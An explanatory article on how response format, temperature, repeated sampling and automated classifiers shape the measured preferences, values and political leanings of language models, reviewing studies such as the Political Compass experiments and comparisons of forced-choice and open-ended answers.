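# How response format and repeated sampling change measured LLM answers

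## How a language model's answer becomes a measurement

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that continues text. Given a question, it produces an answer one small piece at a time. Researchers ask models the questions that pollsters and psychologists ask people, about politics, moral values or preferences, and use the answers to draw conclusions about the model. The recorded answer depends on the model, but also on the form of reply the question allows and on chance, because the same model can answer the same question differently when asked again.

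*The Potential and Challenges of Evaluating Attitudes, Opinions, and Values* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reviews early work in which researchers gave models American opinion polls, the World Values Survey (a questionnaire that social scientists run in many countries) and tests of political orientation. Several of the researchers reported a left-leaning bias. Developers have since begun to publish measurements of this kind. For example, the system card (technical report) that Anthropic issued with Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 covers the model's task preferences under model welfare, the study of whether AI systems have interests that people ought to respect.

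Some company policy already depends on such answers. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026) cites Anthropic's November 2025 commitment to question every model about its retirement beforehand and publish its answers. Yet the research groups that have tried to measure model preferences disagree. One reported that preferences are coherent, and more so in larger models. Another found coherent preferences in 10.4 per cent of the combinations of model and category it tested, and none at all in 54.2 per cent. The groups used different questions, models and formats, so a reader cannot tell which difference caused the disagreement.

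The same process produces benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with known answers, and developers and buyers use the results to rank models. A single run records one answer to each problem, and some of those answers could be different on another run.

### Tokens, sampling and temperature

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Its vocabulary typically holds tens or hundreds of thousands of them. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI systems behave differently from run to run, describes the cycle that produces an answer. The model uses the text so far to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. A part of the software called the decoder then selects one token and adds it to the text, and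 the cycle repeats with the longer text.

The model gives the possible next tokens the same scores each time if the text, the model's parameters and the computing conditions stay fixed. Any deliberate randomness comes from how the decoder picks a token. The decoder can sample, which means picking a token at random according to the tokens' probabilities, or it can decode greedily, which means always picking the most probable token.

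Most systems let the user adjust the probabilities before the draw, through a setting called temperature. If z_i is the score of token i and T is the temperature, the probability of that token is

p_i = exp(z_i/T) / sum_j exp(z_j/T)

where the sum runs over all tokens j in the vocabulary. A high temperature flattens the probabilities and a low one sharpens them.

Suppose a researcher asks whether a model would rather write metaphors or sort words into alphabetical order, and the model must reply with a single token, A for metaphors or B for sorting. At temperature T = 1, it picks metaphors with probability 0.70, so the odds are 7 to 3. Dividing both tokens' scores by T raises the odds to the power 1/T. At T = 0.5, the odds are squared to 49 to 9, and the probability of metaphors rises to just under 0.85. At T = 2, the odds fall to their square root, about 1.53 to 1, and the probability is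 about 0.60. As T approaches 0, the probability of metaphors approaches 1.

The model is the same at all these settings, and only the decoding changes. If a researcher reports that a model "chose metaphors 85 per cent of the time", that figure depends on the temperature as well as the model's preference. At very low temperatures, an option with a probability of 0.51 is chosen every time, just as one with a probability of 0.99 is, so the answers don't show how strong the preference was.

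The arithmetic is the same with more options. Hydari and Iqbal give a customer-service program four possible next actions. The most likely action has a probability of 0.87 at T = 0.5, 0.64 at T = 1 and 0.45 at T = 2, where it is still the most likely although its probability is below half. When the reply is a single token, temperature never changes how the options are ranked by probability.

A temperature of T = 0 would mean dividing by zero, so software usually treats it as a request for greedy decoding. Even then, a commercial service can return different answers to the same prompt, as Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains.

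### When the model reasons before it answers

Many current models write out a passage of reasoning first, and the formula then no longer gives the probability of the final choice directly. The decoder samples the reasoning token by token, and the probabilities for the answer depend on the question and the reasoning together, as *Self-Speculation for Faster Reasoning Models* (2026) describes. To find the probability of an answer, one would have to take every reasoning text the model might write, multiply the probability of that text by the probability of the answer after it, and add up the products. In the notation of *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) this is

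P(y|x) = sum_z π(z|x) · π(y|x, z)

where x is the question, z a reasoning text and y the answer. Nobody can carry out the sum in practice. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, Hydari and Iqbal calculate, there are about 10^94 possible texts of only 20 tokens.

In a simplified, invented example, the model's reasoning opens with "Sorting" with probability 0.4, "Metaphors" with probability 0.3 or "Writing" with probability 0.3. After "Sorting" it chooses metaphors a quarter of the time, and after either of the other words it always chooses metaphors. The overall probability of metaphors at T = 1 is 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.70, as before, but temperature now affects the opening word as well as the answer. At T = 0.5 the probability of metaphors falls to 0.58, and at T = 2 it rises to 0.77. Under greedy decoding the model always opens with "Sorting" and never chooses metaphors, whereas in the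 single-token version it always chose them. This happens because greedy decoding maximises only the probability of the next token, which, as *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, does not maximise the probability of the whole sequence.

The probability of an answer also changes as the model writes. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) treats these changes as a path, with a new set of answer probabilities after each reasoning step. In the invented example, the probability for metaphors starts at 0.70 and changes to either 0.25 or 1 with the first word.

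Ma and colleagues list several studies that recorded the option letter with the highest probability at the first token and ignored any later text. For a reasoning model, this method gives the probability of an answer without the reasoning, which is different from the probability of an answer after it. The workable alternative is to let the model finish, ask the same question again, and count how often it gives each answer. Each independent answer to the same prompt under the same settings is called a repeat.

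### One question in five formats

An item is one question or problem that a researcher puts to a model, such as the choice between metaphors and sorting. The researcher can pose the same item in several response formats, each of which sets the form the answer must take.

| Response format | What the researcher asks | What goes into the data |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | "Which would you rather do: (A) write 40 metaphors or (B) put 40 words in alphabetical order?" | A or B |
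| Expanded choice | The same question, with (C) "no preference" and (D) "it depends" added | A, B, C or D |
| Rating scale | "From 1 to 7, how much would you like to write 40 metaphors?", and separately the same about sorting | Two numbers, which the researcher compares |
| Open-ended text | "How does writing metaphors compare with sorting words, for you?" | A label that a person or another model gives the reply afterwards |
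| Choice inside a task | Both jobs, with the materials for each, and the instruction to choose one and do it | The job the model chooses and carries out |

A forced choice doesn't let a model express indifference. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) object that it combines the strength of a preference, indifference and uncertainty into a single outcome, and their expanded version offers "equal" and "depends" options. With ratings, a model can express indifference by giving two alternatives the same score, but it doesn't see them side by side. With open-ended text, the result depends heavily on who assigns the labels. The term "instrument" therefore refers here to the complete measuring procedure, including its wording, response format and scoring rule.

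In all the rows except the last, the model is asked for a stated preference, which is what it says it prefers in reply to a direct question. The last row yields a revealed preference, which is what a model chooses in a concrete situation or task. The distinction comes from the social sciences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), the economist Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to define preferences by choices and leave out mental states altogether, but most economists declined to do so. The distinction survived because what people say they prefer often differs from what they do. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025), which applies the idea to language models, notes that stated preferences tend to reflect ideals and socially desirable answers.

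Researchers disagree about how concrete a situation has to be for an answer to count as revealed. Gu, Wang and Han first asked models whether it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. They then told the models that they controlled a trolley heading for five people, asked whether to divert it, and treated this second answer as revealed. Mahajan and colleagues also use written dilemmas, such as one in which the model is an AI system monitoring a clinical trial. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, reject the trolley design because the case is hypothetical and the answer has no consequences. In their own experiments, the model had to do the task it picked. One experiment offered a shorter and a longer version of the same job, such as sorting 10 words or 20. Another offered long professional assignments. There the researchers cut the output off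 after 300 tokens to save money, but they did not tell the model this before it chose.

The objection to hypothetical cases seems right, since describing a trolley problem to a model is still only asking it a question, but having the model perform a task doesn't settle everything. In economics experiments the stake is usually money, and few would doubt that people care about it. It is much less clear whether a model is any worse off for doing a dull job, and this is part of what researchers hope to find out. Wang and colleagues avoid the difficulty by using "preference" to mean a disposition to choose one thing over another, without claiming anything about experience. Stated preferences can be read the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a verbal answer can be taken either as a report from introspection or simply as more behaviour. Someone who takes a model's answers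 as behaviour can count them without a theory of its mind.

### Variation that averages away and variation that does not

Suppose the researcher now runs the metaphor item at T = 0.5, collecting 100 forced choices and 100 pairs of ratings in batches of 20. The invented results below show how often the model chose metaphors and how often it rated them higher.

| Format | Batch 1 | Batch 2 | Batch 3 | Batch 4 | Batch 5 | Overall |
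|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | 17 | 15 | 19 | 17 | 16 | 84% |
| Rating scale | 3 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 17% |

Batches within each row differ a little because of random variation between repeats. Some come out high and others low, so the differences tend to cancel in the average. The random error in the average shrinks with the square root of the number of repeats, so collecting 10,000 answers per format instead of 100 would cut it to about a tenth.

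The 67-point gap between the rows is a format effect, a systematic change in the measured answers that the response format causes while the content of the question stays the same. More repeats would only measure the gap more precisely. A researcher who had used only forced choice would have concluded that the model reliably prefers metaphors, while one who had used only the rating scale would have concluded that it reliably prefers sorting, and both could have replicated their results repeatedly.

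Real models also respond differently depending on the format. *STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov et al., 2026) found that, at temperature zero, GLM-4.7 rated one response to a situation highest but chose a different one in all eight head-to-head comparisons. When it answered freely, it raised still other considerations.

The study design partly determines which kind of variation an influence produces. If metaphors always stand first in the list, a model's tendency to choose the first option pushes every repeat the same way. Wang and colleagues shuffled the two positions at random on each trial, so this tendency favoured each task about equally often. Researchers can similarly use several formats and estimate how much of the total variation each source contributes, as Hung did with five instruments.

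Metrology, the science of measurement, has long separated random error from systematic error. JCGM, the joint committee that publishes the field's international vocabulary, defines random error as the part that varies unpredictably when someone repeats a measurement, and systematic error as the part that stays constant or varies predictably. Random error is generally assumed to average zero. The definition of systematic error assumes there is a reference value, such as the reading of a much better thermometer, that can be used to calculate the error and correct for it. Nobody has a reference value for how much a model prefers metaphors. The 67 points are a difference between two instruments, and we can't tell from the figures alone which one to believe.

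## Choosing between forced-choice and open-ended questions

Long before language models existed, survey researchers had to choose between closed questions, which give people a list of answers to pick from, and open questions, which let them reply in their own words. In an American experiment, the sociologists Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked what is most important for children to learn to prepare them for life. About 62 per cent of people chose "to think for themselves" when it was on a list of answers, but only about 5 per cent gave an answer of that kind when there was no list.

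Forced-choice and open-ended questions can produce different figures without either being wrong. A list reminds people of answers they agree with but would not have thought of, and it discourages answers that are missing from it. An open question records what comes to mind, which may leave out things people take for granted. *Too Open for Opinion?* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reviews the later research on this trade-off. Open questions can reveal views that researchers did not anticipate, and they reduce guessing. They can also bring more refusals and "don't know" answers, and researchers must sort the replies into categories before counting them.

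The main reasons to ask language models closed questions are that a program can read off a letter or a number and that every model answers on the same scale. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends fixed choices on the grounds that its experiment needed millions of answers, and longer free-text replies would have made it impractical. Most researchers also use closed questions. Of 53 studies that used language models to simulate people, Ma, Cao and colleagues found only 11 that collected any free text and 4 that relied mainly on it. But people who discuss politics with a chatbot rarely give it a numbered list of answers, so a closed question may measure something that users never see.

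### The Political Compass experiments

Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues made and tested this objection in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024). They used the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire of 62 propositions such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents must choose "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" or "strongly agree". A weighted sum of the answers places them on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. The test's owners keep the weights secret, but *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) reconstructed them by submitting answers and recording the scores. A few changed answers can visibly move a model's position, because switching one economic item from one extreme option to the other moves the result by 1.11 points on average, and switching a social item moves it by 0.47.

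Röttger and colleagues found 12 earlier studies that had given the test to language models, ten of which used prompts that pushed the model to pick one of the four options. To see how this pressure affected answers, they ran their own experiments on up to ten models, all released in 2023: three sizes of Llama 2, two versions of Mistral 7B, the related model Zephyr, and two versions each of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They set the temperature to zero to remove random variation from sampling.

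The researchers first listed the four options without telling the model that it had to choose, and counted an answer as valid if it picked exactly one. Zephyr and three of the four GPT models gave no valid answers, and the remaining GPT model gave one. The share of valid answers ranged from 6.5 to 45.2 per cent for the Llama 2 models, and was 71.0 and 75.8 per cent for the two Mistral versions. Two of the researchers then read 100 of the invalid answers. In 95 of them the model stressed that it could not express an opinion, but most of these still discussed the proposition, with 63 giving arguments for both sides and 22 for one side. Only 6 of the 100 were outright refusals.

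The models then received four increasingly forceful instructions. The first was to answer only with the label. The second added that the model had to pick one of the four options, the third that the user would otherwise lose their job, and the fourth that the user's grandmother would also die. The GPT-4 models gave few or no valid answers under any instruction. The GPT-3.5 models gave valid answers at least 80.6 per cent of the time, and one Mistral version always did. The Llama 2 models followed the plain instructions but stopped complying when the prompt included threats of bad consequences. Only valid answers can be scored, so the wording of the instruction partly determines which models a study can compare.

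The researchers then tested the two most compliant models, Mistral 7B (version 0.1) and GPT-3.5 (version 1106), with ten wordings of the opening question, for example asking for the model's "view" instead of its "opinion". They kept the propositions and options the same. Both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the map but moved within it. Between two of the wordings, Mistral went from −3.6 to −6.0 on the economic axis and from −5.2 to −3.5 on the social axis. GPT-3.5 went from −1.5 to −3.2 on the economic axis and from −1.9 to −4.4 on the social axis. Each model's move across the map is longer than the distance between the test's own placements of Joe Biden and Donald Trump in 2020. Depending on the wording, Mistral gave contradictory answers to 14 of the 62 propositions, and GPT-3.5 to 23.

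In the last experiment, the researchers removed the answer options. They used ten new prompts to ask the same two models, GPT-3.5 and Mistral, for an opinion on each of the 62 propositions in a blog post, an opinion piece, a podcast or a similar setting. GPT-4 labelled each text as agreeing, disagreeing or neither, and the researchers compared the majority answer across the ten prompts in each format. GPT-3.5 changed from majority agreement to majority disagreement on 19 propositions, and Mistral did so on 23. Neither model changed from disagreement to agreement on any. On the economic axis, 66.6 per cent of GPT-3.5's changes and 70.0 per cent of Mistral's were to the right. On the social axis, 84.6 and 69.2 per cent were towards the libertarian end.

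The one-way pattern suggests that a general tendency to agree or disagree, rather than a change of political position, made the models appear further right when they could answer freely. The test has propositions from both sides of politics, so a real change of position should have produced some changes towards agreement. The models may have tended to agree with any statement that came with a list of options, which survey researchers call acquiescence when people do it, or to disagree with any statement they had to write an essay about. Röttger and colleagues mention the second tendency, and 79 per cent of the 200 texts they labelled by hand disagreed with the proposition. Either tendency would be a real effect of the response format, but it would have no political content until the scoring rule converted it into a political position.

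The free-text prompts also restricted the model's answers by telling it to take a "clear stance by either agreeing or disagreeing". Only 10 of the 200 hand-labelled texts fell under "neither", whereas most of the invalid answers in the first experiment had argued both sides. The instruction let the researchers compare the two formats on the same terms, but the experiment doesn't show what these models would have written if a user had just brought up the topic. It also changed the task from answering a question to writing a blog post, so it cannot separate the effect of removing the options from the effect of the new task.

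### Results for newer models

Researchers still use the Political Compass Test, though some doubt its validity. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) collected about 3,000 test results from models further trained on eight datasets, and found that the type of dataset had no significant effect on the results. It also questions whether such tests are valid for language models.

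*Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful evidence on current models. It tested ten models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, on topics such as immigration and gun control in the United States, Britain and Australia. It mainly examined loaded language, for instance whether a question about "illegal immigrants" gets a different answer from one about "undocumented migrants". Questions were asked both on a five-point multiple-choice scale and as free text, and each prompt was repeated five times. For the seven models with downloadable weights, scores in the two formats correlated at 0.58, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell exactly together. The two formats put the model on the same side of the issue in 70.6 per cent of matched cases.

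That leaves about three cases in ten where the answers did not fall on the same side, which is close to the 31 and 37 per cent of propositions on which Röttger and colleagues saw majorities reverse. The similarity may be a coincidence, because a reversed majority is a stricter criterion than a mismatch, which could include cases where one answer was neutral. Still, the problem persists in models newer than those of 2023.

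Neither format was consistently more sensitive to how a question was framed. Loaded terms had more effect on multiple-choice answers than on free text in nine of the ten models, the opposite of what Macmillan-Scott and colleagues had predicted. One-sided premises, such as a claim that immigration strains public services, had more effect on free text in eight of the ten. The two formats also set somewhat different tasks, so the researchers do not attribute these differences to the format alone.

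The answer format can also change which model looks worst. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber, 2026) gave three small models the same items as multiple-choice questions, rating scales and open questions, and collected ten answers to each version at a temperature of 0.7. One item describes a girl who finds her mathematics class too easy and a boy who is afraid of failing because mathematics is too hard, and asks who is bad at mathematics. Gemma 12B chose "undetermined" in the multiple-choice version and strongly disagreed on the rating scale that the boy is bad at mathematics, but answered "The boy" to the open question.

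Across all items, Mistral 7B was the most biased of the three models in multiple choice and the least biased in free text, so a ranking of models can depend on the response format. The change between formats was larger than the effects of reordering the options or asking for reasons. These models have between 7 and 12 billion parameters, and the size of the effect may be different in leading systems.

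Researchers don't agree on what removing the options generally does. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two findings on survey questions. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that models' multiple-choice answers drift towards random choice after correction for option order and labels. Kabir and colleagues found that cultural patterns in the answers become stronger when the closed options are removed. Both findings would fit the view that closed questions hide preferences. In *CDEval*, however, GPT-4's free-text answers showed no preference in five of the six cases checked.

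*Generative Value Conflicts Reveal LLM Priorities* (Liu et al., 2025) found that models shifted from protective values, such as harmlessness, towards personal values, such as user autonomy, when the evaluation was open-ended rather than multiple-choice. If this holds widely, a developer who relied on multiple-choice tests would overestimate how cautious a model is in conversation.

### Short answers and long ones

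The open-ended format covers answers from one sentence to several pages long. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, compared the values that models favour in short decisions with those they favour in long arguments. They used 1,360 everyday dilemmas, each with two possible actions and a set of values linked to each action. In one, a woman must decide whether to disclose her health status. Disclosure is linked to honesty and courage, among other values, and silence to independence and privacy.

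For the short answers, the model chose an action. Nair and Wang then estimated the strength of each of 301 values with TrueSkill, a method for rating players in online team games. Each action is treated as a team of values, and the team's strength is the sum of its values' strengths. When the model chooses disclosure, for example, the estimates for honesty and courage go up and those for independence and privacy go down. Over many dilemmas, the estimates can show which of the values behind the chosen actions were responsible for the choices.

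For the long answers, the model was told to write 5, 10 or 20 arguments about the same dilemma and put the values it preferred first. GPT-4o split the text into arguments and assigned values to each. A value's score depended on how early it appeared. If privacy first came up in the second of ten arguments, its position was 2/10, or 0.2. Nair and Wang averaged these positions over all the answers that mentioned the value, then reversed the sign so that early values scored higher.

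The correlations between the two sets of scores were weak in all five model families tested. Training to follow human preferences improved the correlations only modestly. Length also mattered within the long format, where answers with 10 and 20 arguments agreed with each other better than either did with answers with 5.

Some of this weakness may come from the scoring. The short score measures which values win a conflict, and the long score measures which ones a writer mentions first. A person might open an essay with the most familiar argument and still decide the case on another one, even after being told to start with the most important. Random variation between repeats also weakens correlations. In the classical theory of test scores,

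r_observed = r_true × √(R_1 × R_2)

where R_1 and R_2 are the reliabilities of the two scores, meaning how well each one would correlate with a fresh measurement of the same kind. With reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, two scores that measured exactly the same preferences would show a correlation of only 0.63. Nair and Wang sampled ten long answers per dilemma at a temperature of 0.9 and found that one model, OLMo 7B, agreed poorly even with itself. They suggest that this may explain its weak correlation between short and long answers. All the models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, and larger ones may be steadier.

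### Evidence that formats agree

Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, found that large models, those with at least 34 billion parameters, were relatively consistent across formats, a more favourable conclusion than that of Röttger and colleagues. They used GPT-4 to help write more than 8,000 questions on over 300 topics, and tested models including GPT-4o and Llama 3. In the multiple-choice version they recorded the probabilities of the option letters. In the open-ended version they used Llama 3 to classify each response as supporting or opposing the topic. They then measured the distance between the two sets of answers, where 0 means identical and about 0.46 means a complete switch from support to opposition.

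The models were somewhat less consistent in free text than in multiple choice. Yi's answers to related questions were 27 per cent more consistent when it had options to choose from, and those of StabilityAI's Japanese version of Llama 2 were 57 per cent more consistent. Llama 2's answers were 20 per cent less consistent with options.

The disagreement with Röttger and colleagues is smaller than it looks. Their free-text experiment used a 7-billion-parameter model and GPT-3.5, whereas Moore and colleagues drew their main conclusion from larger models. Moore and colleagues also included uncontroversial topics such as Thanksgiving, on which models were more consistent than on euthanasia. The choice of measure matters too, because an average distance can be small even when a minority of answers reverse completely, while a count of reversals detects those answers. Moore and colleagues also report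 that models were at least as consistent as people, but the human participants answered only reworded and related questions, not open-ended ones, so there is no human baseline for the effect of format.

Another kind of agreement is between choices and ratings. Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Emotional Labor Strategy Preferences in LLM Personas*, had GPT-5.4 play 50 fictional characters in 500 social situations. In each situation, the character could fake an emotion, try to change the feeling itself (which psychologists call deep acting) or show the real feeling. The researchers first had the model choose one option, then repeated the experiment with the model rating each option from 1 to 5, to test whether a character's personality predicted its behaviour in both formats.

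| Personality trait and behaviour | Correlation with choices | Correlation with ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness and deep acting | +0.597 | +0.626 |
| Conscientiousness and showing the real feeling | −0.570 | −0.516 |
| Emotional stability and deep acting | +0.522 | +0.503 |
| Agreeableness and faking | −0.276 | +0.123 |
| Agreeableness and showing the real feeling | −0.072 | +0.186 |

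Every statistically significant correlation kept its direction. The 4 of 15 that changed sign, including the last two in the table, were not significant in either format. This is good evidence that the strong relationships did not come from forcing a choice. But it is little help in judging how often the model prefers each behaviour, because a rating scale that raised every character's score for deep acting by the same amount would distort the overall level without changing the correlations.

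Forced choice may have an advantage over rating scales, because it makes it harder for a model to give itself high marks for every attractive trait. Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding LLM Personality Measurement*, gave personality tests in both formats to six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The forced-choice test distinguished the models better, and temperature affected its results less. But clearer differences aren't necessarily more accurate, because a forced choice can turn a slight preference into a consistent one.

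Ratings can mislead in the opposite way, because averaging them can make a biased model look neutral. Merzlyakova and colleagues found average bias scores near zero on questions whose correct answer was "unknown", although the models often gave extreme ratings. Strong agreement with stereotypes on some items cancelled out strong disagreement on others.

The effect of removing the options is easier to interpret when questions have correct answers. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) took difficult science questions from the GPQA benchmark and deleted the answer options. Average accuracy across 11 models fell from 0.66 to 0.51, and the best model's accuracy fell from 0.91 to 0.77. On *ORQA* (2026), a test of professional knowledge, scores fell by about 7 to 9 points, but the ranking of the leading models did not change. Options help because a model can guess among them or recognise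 an answer it could not have produced.

### Turning free text into data

Researchers must assign an open-ended answer to a category before they can compare it with a forced-choice one. In survey research, as Ma, Cao and colleagues describe, researchers first write a codebook that defines the categories and gives rules for doubtful cases. At least two trained people then label the same replies independently and settle disagreements by discussion or with a third person. Language models now do much of this labeling, because people cannot read hundreds of thousands of answers. Researchers usually check the model's labels by having people label a sample and measuring how often the model agrees with them.

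Röttger and colleagues did this carefully. Two of them labelled 200 texts and disagreed on only 5. GPT-4 then matched the agreed labels in 99 per cent of the Mistral texts and all of the GPT-3.5 ones. Raw agreement can flatter a classifier when one label is very common, since a program that answered "disagree" every time would have been right on 79 per cent of these texts. Researchers therefore often report a statistic called kappa,

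κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement to expect by chance from how common each label is. Here 16 per cent of the texts agreed with the proposition, 79 per cent disagreed and 5 per cent did neither, so chance agreement is about 0.16² + 0.79² + 0.05² = 0.65. With observed agreement of 0.975, kappa comes to about 0.93, which matches the value that the researchers report for the two human labellers.

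However, these texts were unusually easy to classify because the prompt had required a clear stance. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues had the harder task of scoring political texts on a five-point scale. They used three language models as judges and took the median score. In a sample of 200 texts, the median was within one point of the human score for 95.0 per cent, but on the same side of the issue for only 80.5 per cent.

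An error rate of that size can look like a format effect. Suppose that a model supports a policy in 80 per cent of its answers in both formats. In multiple choice, a program reads the letters without error and reports 80 per cent. In free text, the model surrounds its support with caveats, so the classifier recognises only 75 per cent of the supportive texts. It also wrongly labels 5 per cent of the other texts as supportive. The measured support is then

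0.80 × 0.75 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.61

The researcher measures a 19-point difference between formats, although the model's positions were the same in both. This error is systematic, so more repeats would not remove it.

If the error rates are known, the researcher can correct for them. Let m be the measured share of support, s the share of supportive texts that the classifier labels correctly and c the share of other texts that it labels correctly. The true share is then

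p = (m + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

which in the example gives 0.56/0.70 = 0.80. The values of s and c have to come from human labels on the same kind of text. A classifier that works well on blunt answers may fail on cautious ones, and if one model writes more cautiously than another, the errors can change their ranking too.

The same reasoning applies to the 70.6 per cent agreement between formats that Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found. If every model had taken the same side in both formats but the judges had put a fifth of the texts on the wrong side, the measured agreement would have been only about 80 per cent. Classification errors could therefore account for much of the apparent disagreement. This estimate is rough because the proportions in the hand-labelled sample may differ from those in the full data.

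The choice of judge can affect results as much as the response format. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues measured how often changing loaded terms reversed a model's position. In multiple choice, the rate was 24.0 per cent. In free text, it ranged from 7.8 to 20.5 per cent depending on which judge scored the answers, so the gap between formats ranged from 3.5 to 16.2 points. Their main finding, that loaded language moves answers in the expected direction, held with every judge.

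Pairs of judges chose the same broad category for 39.7 to 57.8 per cent of texts from the three commercial models, compared with 70.2 to 78.1 per cent for the other models. The human labels covered only the models with downloadable weights, so nobody had checked the judges on the commercial models' texts. Agreement was probably lower on these texts because the commercial models write more balanced answers, which are harder to classify, but it is hard to be sure without human labels.

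Agreement between language models is weaker evidence that labels are correct than agreement with people. Moore and colleagues compared Llama 3's labels with those of Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o and found a median kappa of 0.7, but they acknowledge that language models may all miss the same things. Nair and Wang also used GPT-4o to identify the values in each argument, and manually checked samples of its output.

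The categories used to classify free-text answers can create a difference between formats even when the classifier follows its instructions perfectly. Merzlyakova and colleagues sorted free-text answers into the original multiple-choice options, one of which was "unknown". That label covered refusals, evasions, a few off-topic answers, and answers that recognised the question as ambiguous. Bias scores fell in free text partly because so many answers were labelled "unknown". The scores alone don't show whether the models were less biased in free text or only said less. Separate labels for refusals and reasoned uncertainty would have made the result easier to interpret.

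### Which format suits which claim

A closed format is best for showing that one model scores higher than another, because every model faces the same options and the scoring adds no error of its own. The comparison can hold even if absolute scores shift. Didenko and colleagues gave 20 models two-option scenarios about cultural values and found that the models kept roughly the same order across topics, roles, languages and temperatures, even where scores moved by more than a fifth of the scale. But they used only one format, and the reversal that Merzlyakova and colleagues found for Mistral 7B is a reason to repeat a ranking in a second format before attributing it to the models themselves.

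A researcher making claims about what users will read has to collect free text from prompts that resemble real requests and don't tell the model to take a side. Röttger and colleagues recommend this, along with limiting conclusions to the setting tested. Their advice is sound, although labeling the answers takes a lot of work. A study of political slant in essays should hand-label essays from every model it compares, including a good number of the balanced ones.

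A closed question is sometimes the more realistic choice, as when a company uses a model to approve or reject applications. In such cases, whether the question is concrete matters more than whether it is open-ended. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave 66 models a Swiss political questionnaire, and they came out left of centre. Barmettler then gave flagship models the official summaries of 48 real referendums and asked for a yes or a no. The eight models that answered often enough to analyse agreed most with parties of the centre and centre-right. Both tests used closed questions, so free text can't explain the difference, but the change from four options to two may explain part of it.

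The referendum votes also show why a test needs items that favor each side. Grok 4.20 voted yes on only 3 of the 48 proposals and Mistral Large on 8, and both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. If the list had contained only progressive proposals, both models would have looked firmly right-wing. Anyone using agree-or-disagree questions can check for a general tendency to agree or disagree by including statements from both sides and counting how often the model agrees overall.

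Ratings tell a researcher more about the strength of a preference than a single choice does, provided that the report gives the spread of the ratings as well as the average. When the possible answers are unknown, it makes sense to start with open questions and build the list of options from the replies. With a list written in advance, researchers can only learn how a model divides its answers among their own ideas.

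The claim that a model holds some value in general is the hardest to support. It requires similar results from at least one closed and one open format, and a hand-labelled sample large enough to show that the classifier did not cause the similarity or any remaining difference. Few studies so far meet that standard. When the formats disagree, a researcher can still report both results and say which use of the model each one resembles.

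## Deciding whether the model may answer "neither" or decline

A forced choice looks the same in the data whether the model has a real preference, is indifferent, or is uncertain. It also looks the same if the model's answer depends on details the question left out, or if the model would have rejected the question had the prompt not required it to pick a letter.

*Utility Engineering*, a 2025 study by Mazeika and colleagues, made GPT-4o choose between saving lives in different countries, and reported that the model valued lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China above lives in the United States. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, had GPT-4o compare every pair of 11 countries from that study in both directions, three times each. On a four-point scale, which has no midpoint, some countries scored higher than others. On a five-point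 scale with "no preference" in the middle, GPT-4o chose the midpoint for every pair, so all 11 countries tied at exactly 0.50.

A model with no preference may still lean consistently towards one option when forced to choose, because of a loose association such as risk with bright colours. In *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models answer on behalf of invented users. For example, they described a user who likes risk and has no preference about colours, and asked whether that user would pick a bright orange phone case or a grey one. In five models with downloadable weights, reversing an unrelated trait such as the attitude to risk shifted the choice by more than 15 percentage points in 37.7 to 76.3 per cent of 477 test cases. When the prompt gave the user a definite preference, such shifts occurred in at most 3.6 per cent of cases. The models'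 choices shifted even though they often reported correctly that the user had no preference. The models were playing assigned characters, so the result may not carry over to their own preferences.

### Neutral answers as a trained habit

Allowing neutral answers can cause the opposite error. Developers train models to sound balanced on contested subjects, so a model may pick "it depends" even if it would favor one side when it had to act.

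*The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after this training. Asked to continue the sentence "Abortion access in America should be", the earlier version wrote that it should be a right, while the trained version called the topic complex and summarised both sides. While the models wrote, Tam then pushed their internal activity towards patterns associated with partisan tweets by members of Congress. The earlier version's text became partisan, but the trained version's stayed balanced. Tam concludes that training had cut the link between the political associations and the output without removing the associations.

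This evidence comes from one small model and doesn't settle which format to trust. Tam also argues that forced-choice political tests may produce left-leaning results because they prevent the model from giving the balanced answer it would otherwise give. Whether an association that no longer affects normal output should count as a leaning is partly a matter of definition, but the association matters in practice if a different prompt can make it affect output again.

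Models also differ in how readily they stay neutral. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) examined texts on 107 issues in the 2026 Swedish election. GPT's texts were mostly neutral or ambivalent on 77 issues, whereas most of Grok's supported the proposition on 50. If a researcher dropped the neutral texts, they would be comparing the two models largely on different issues.

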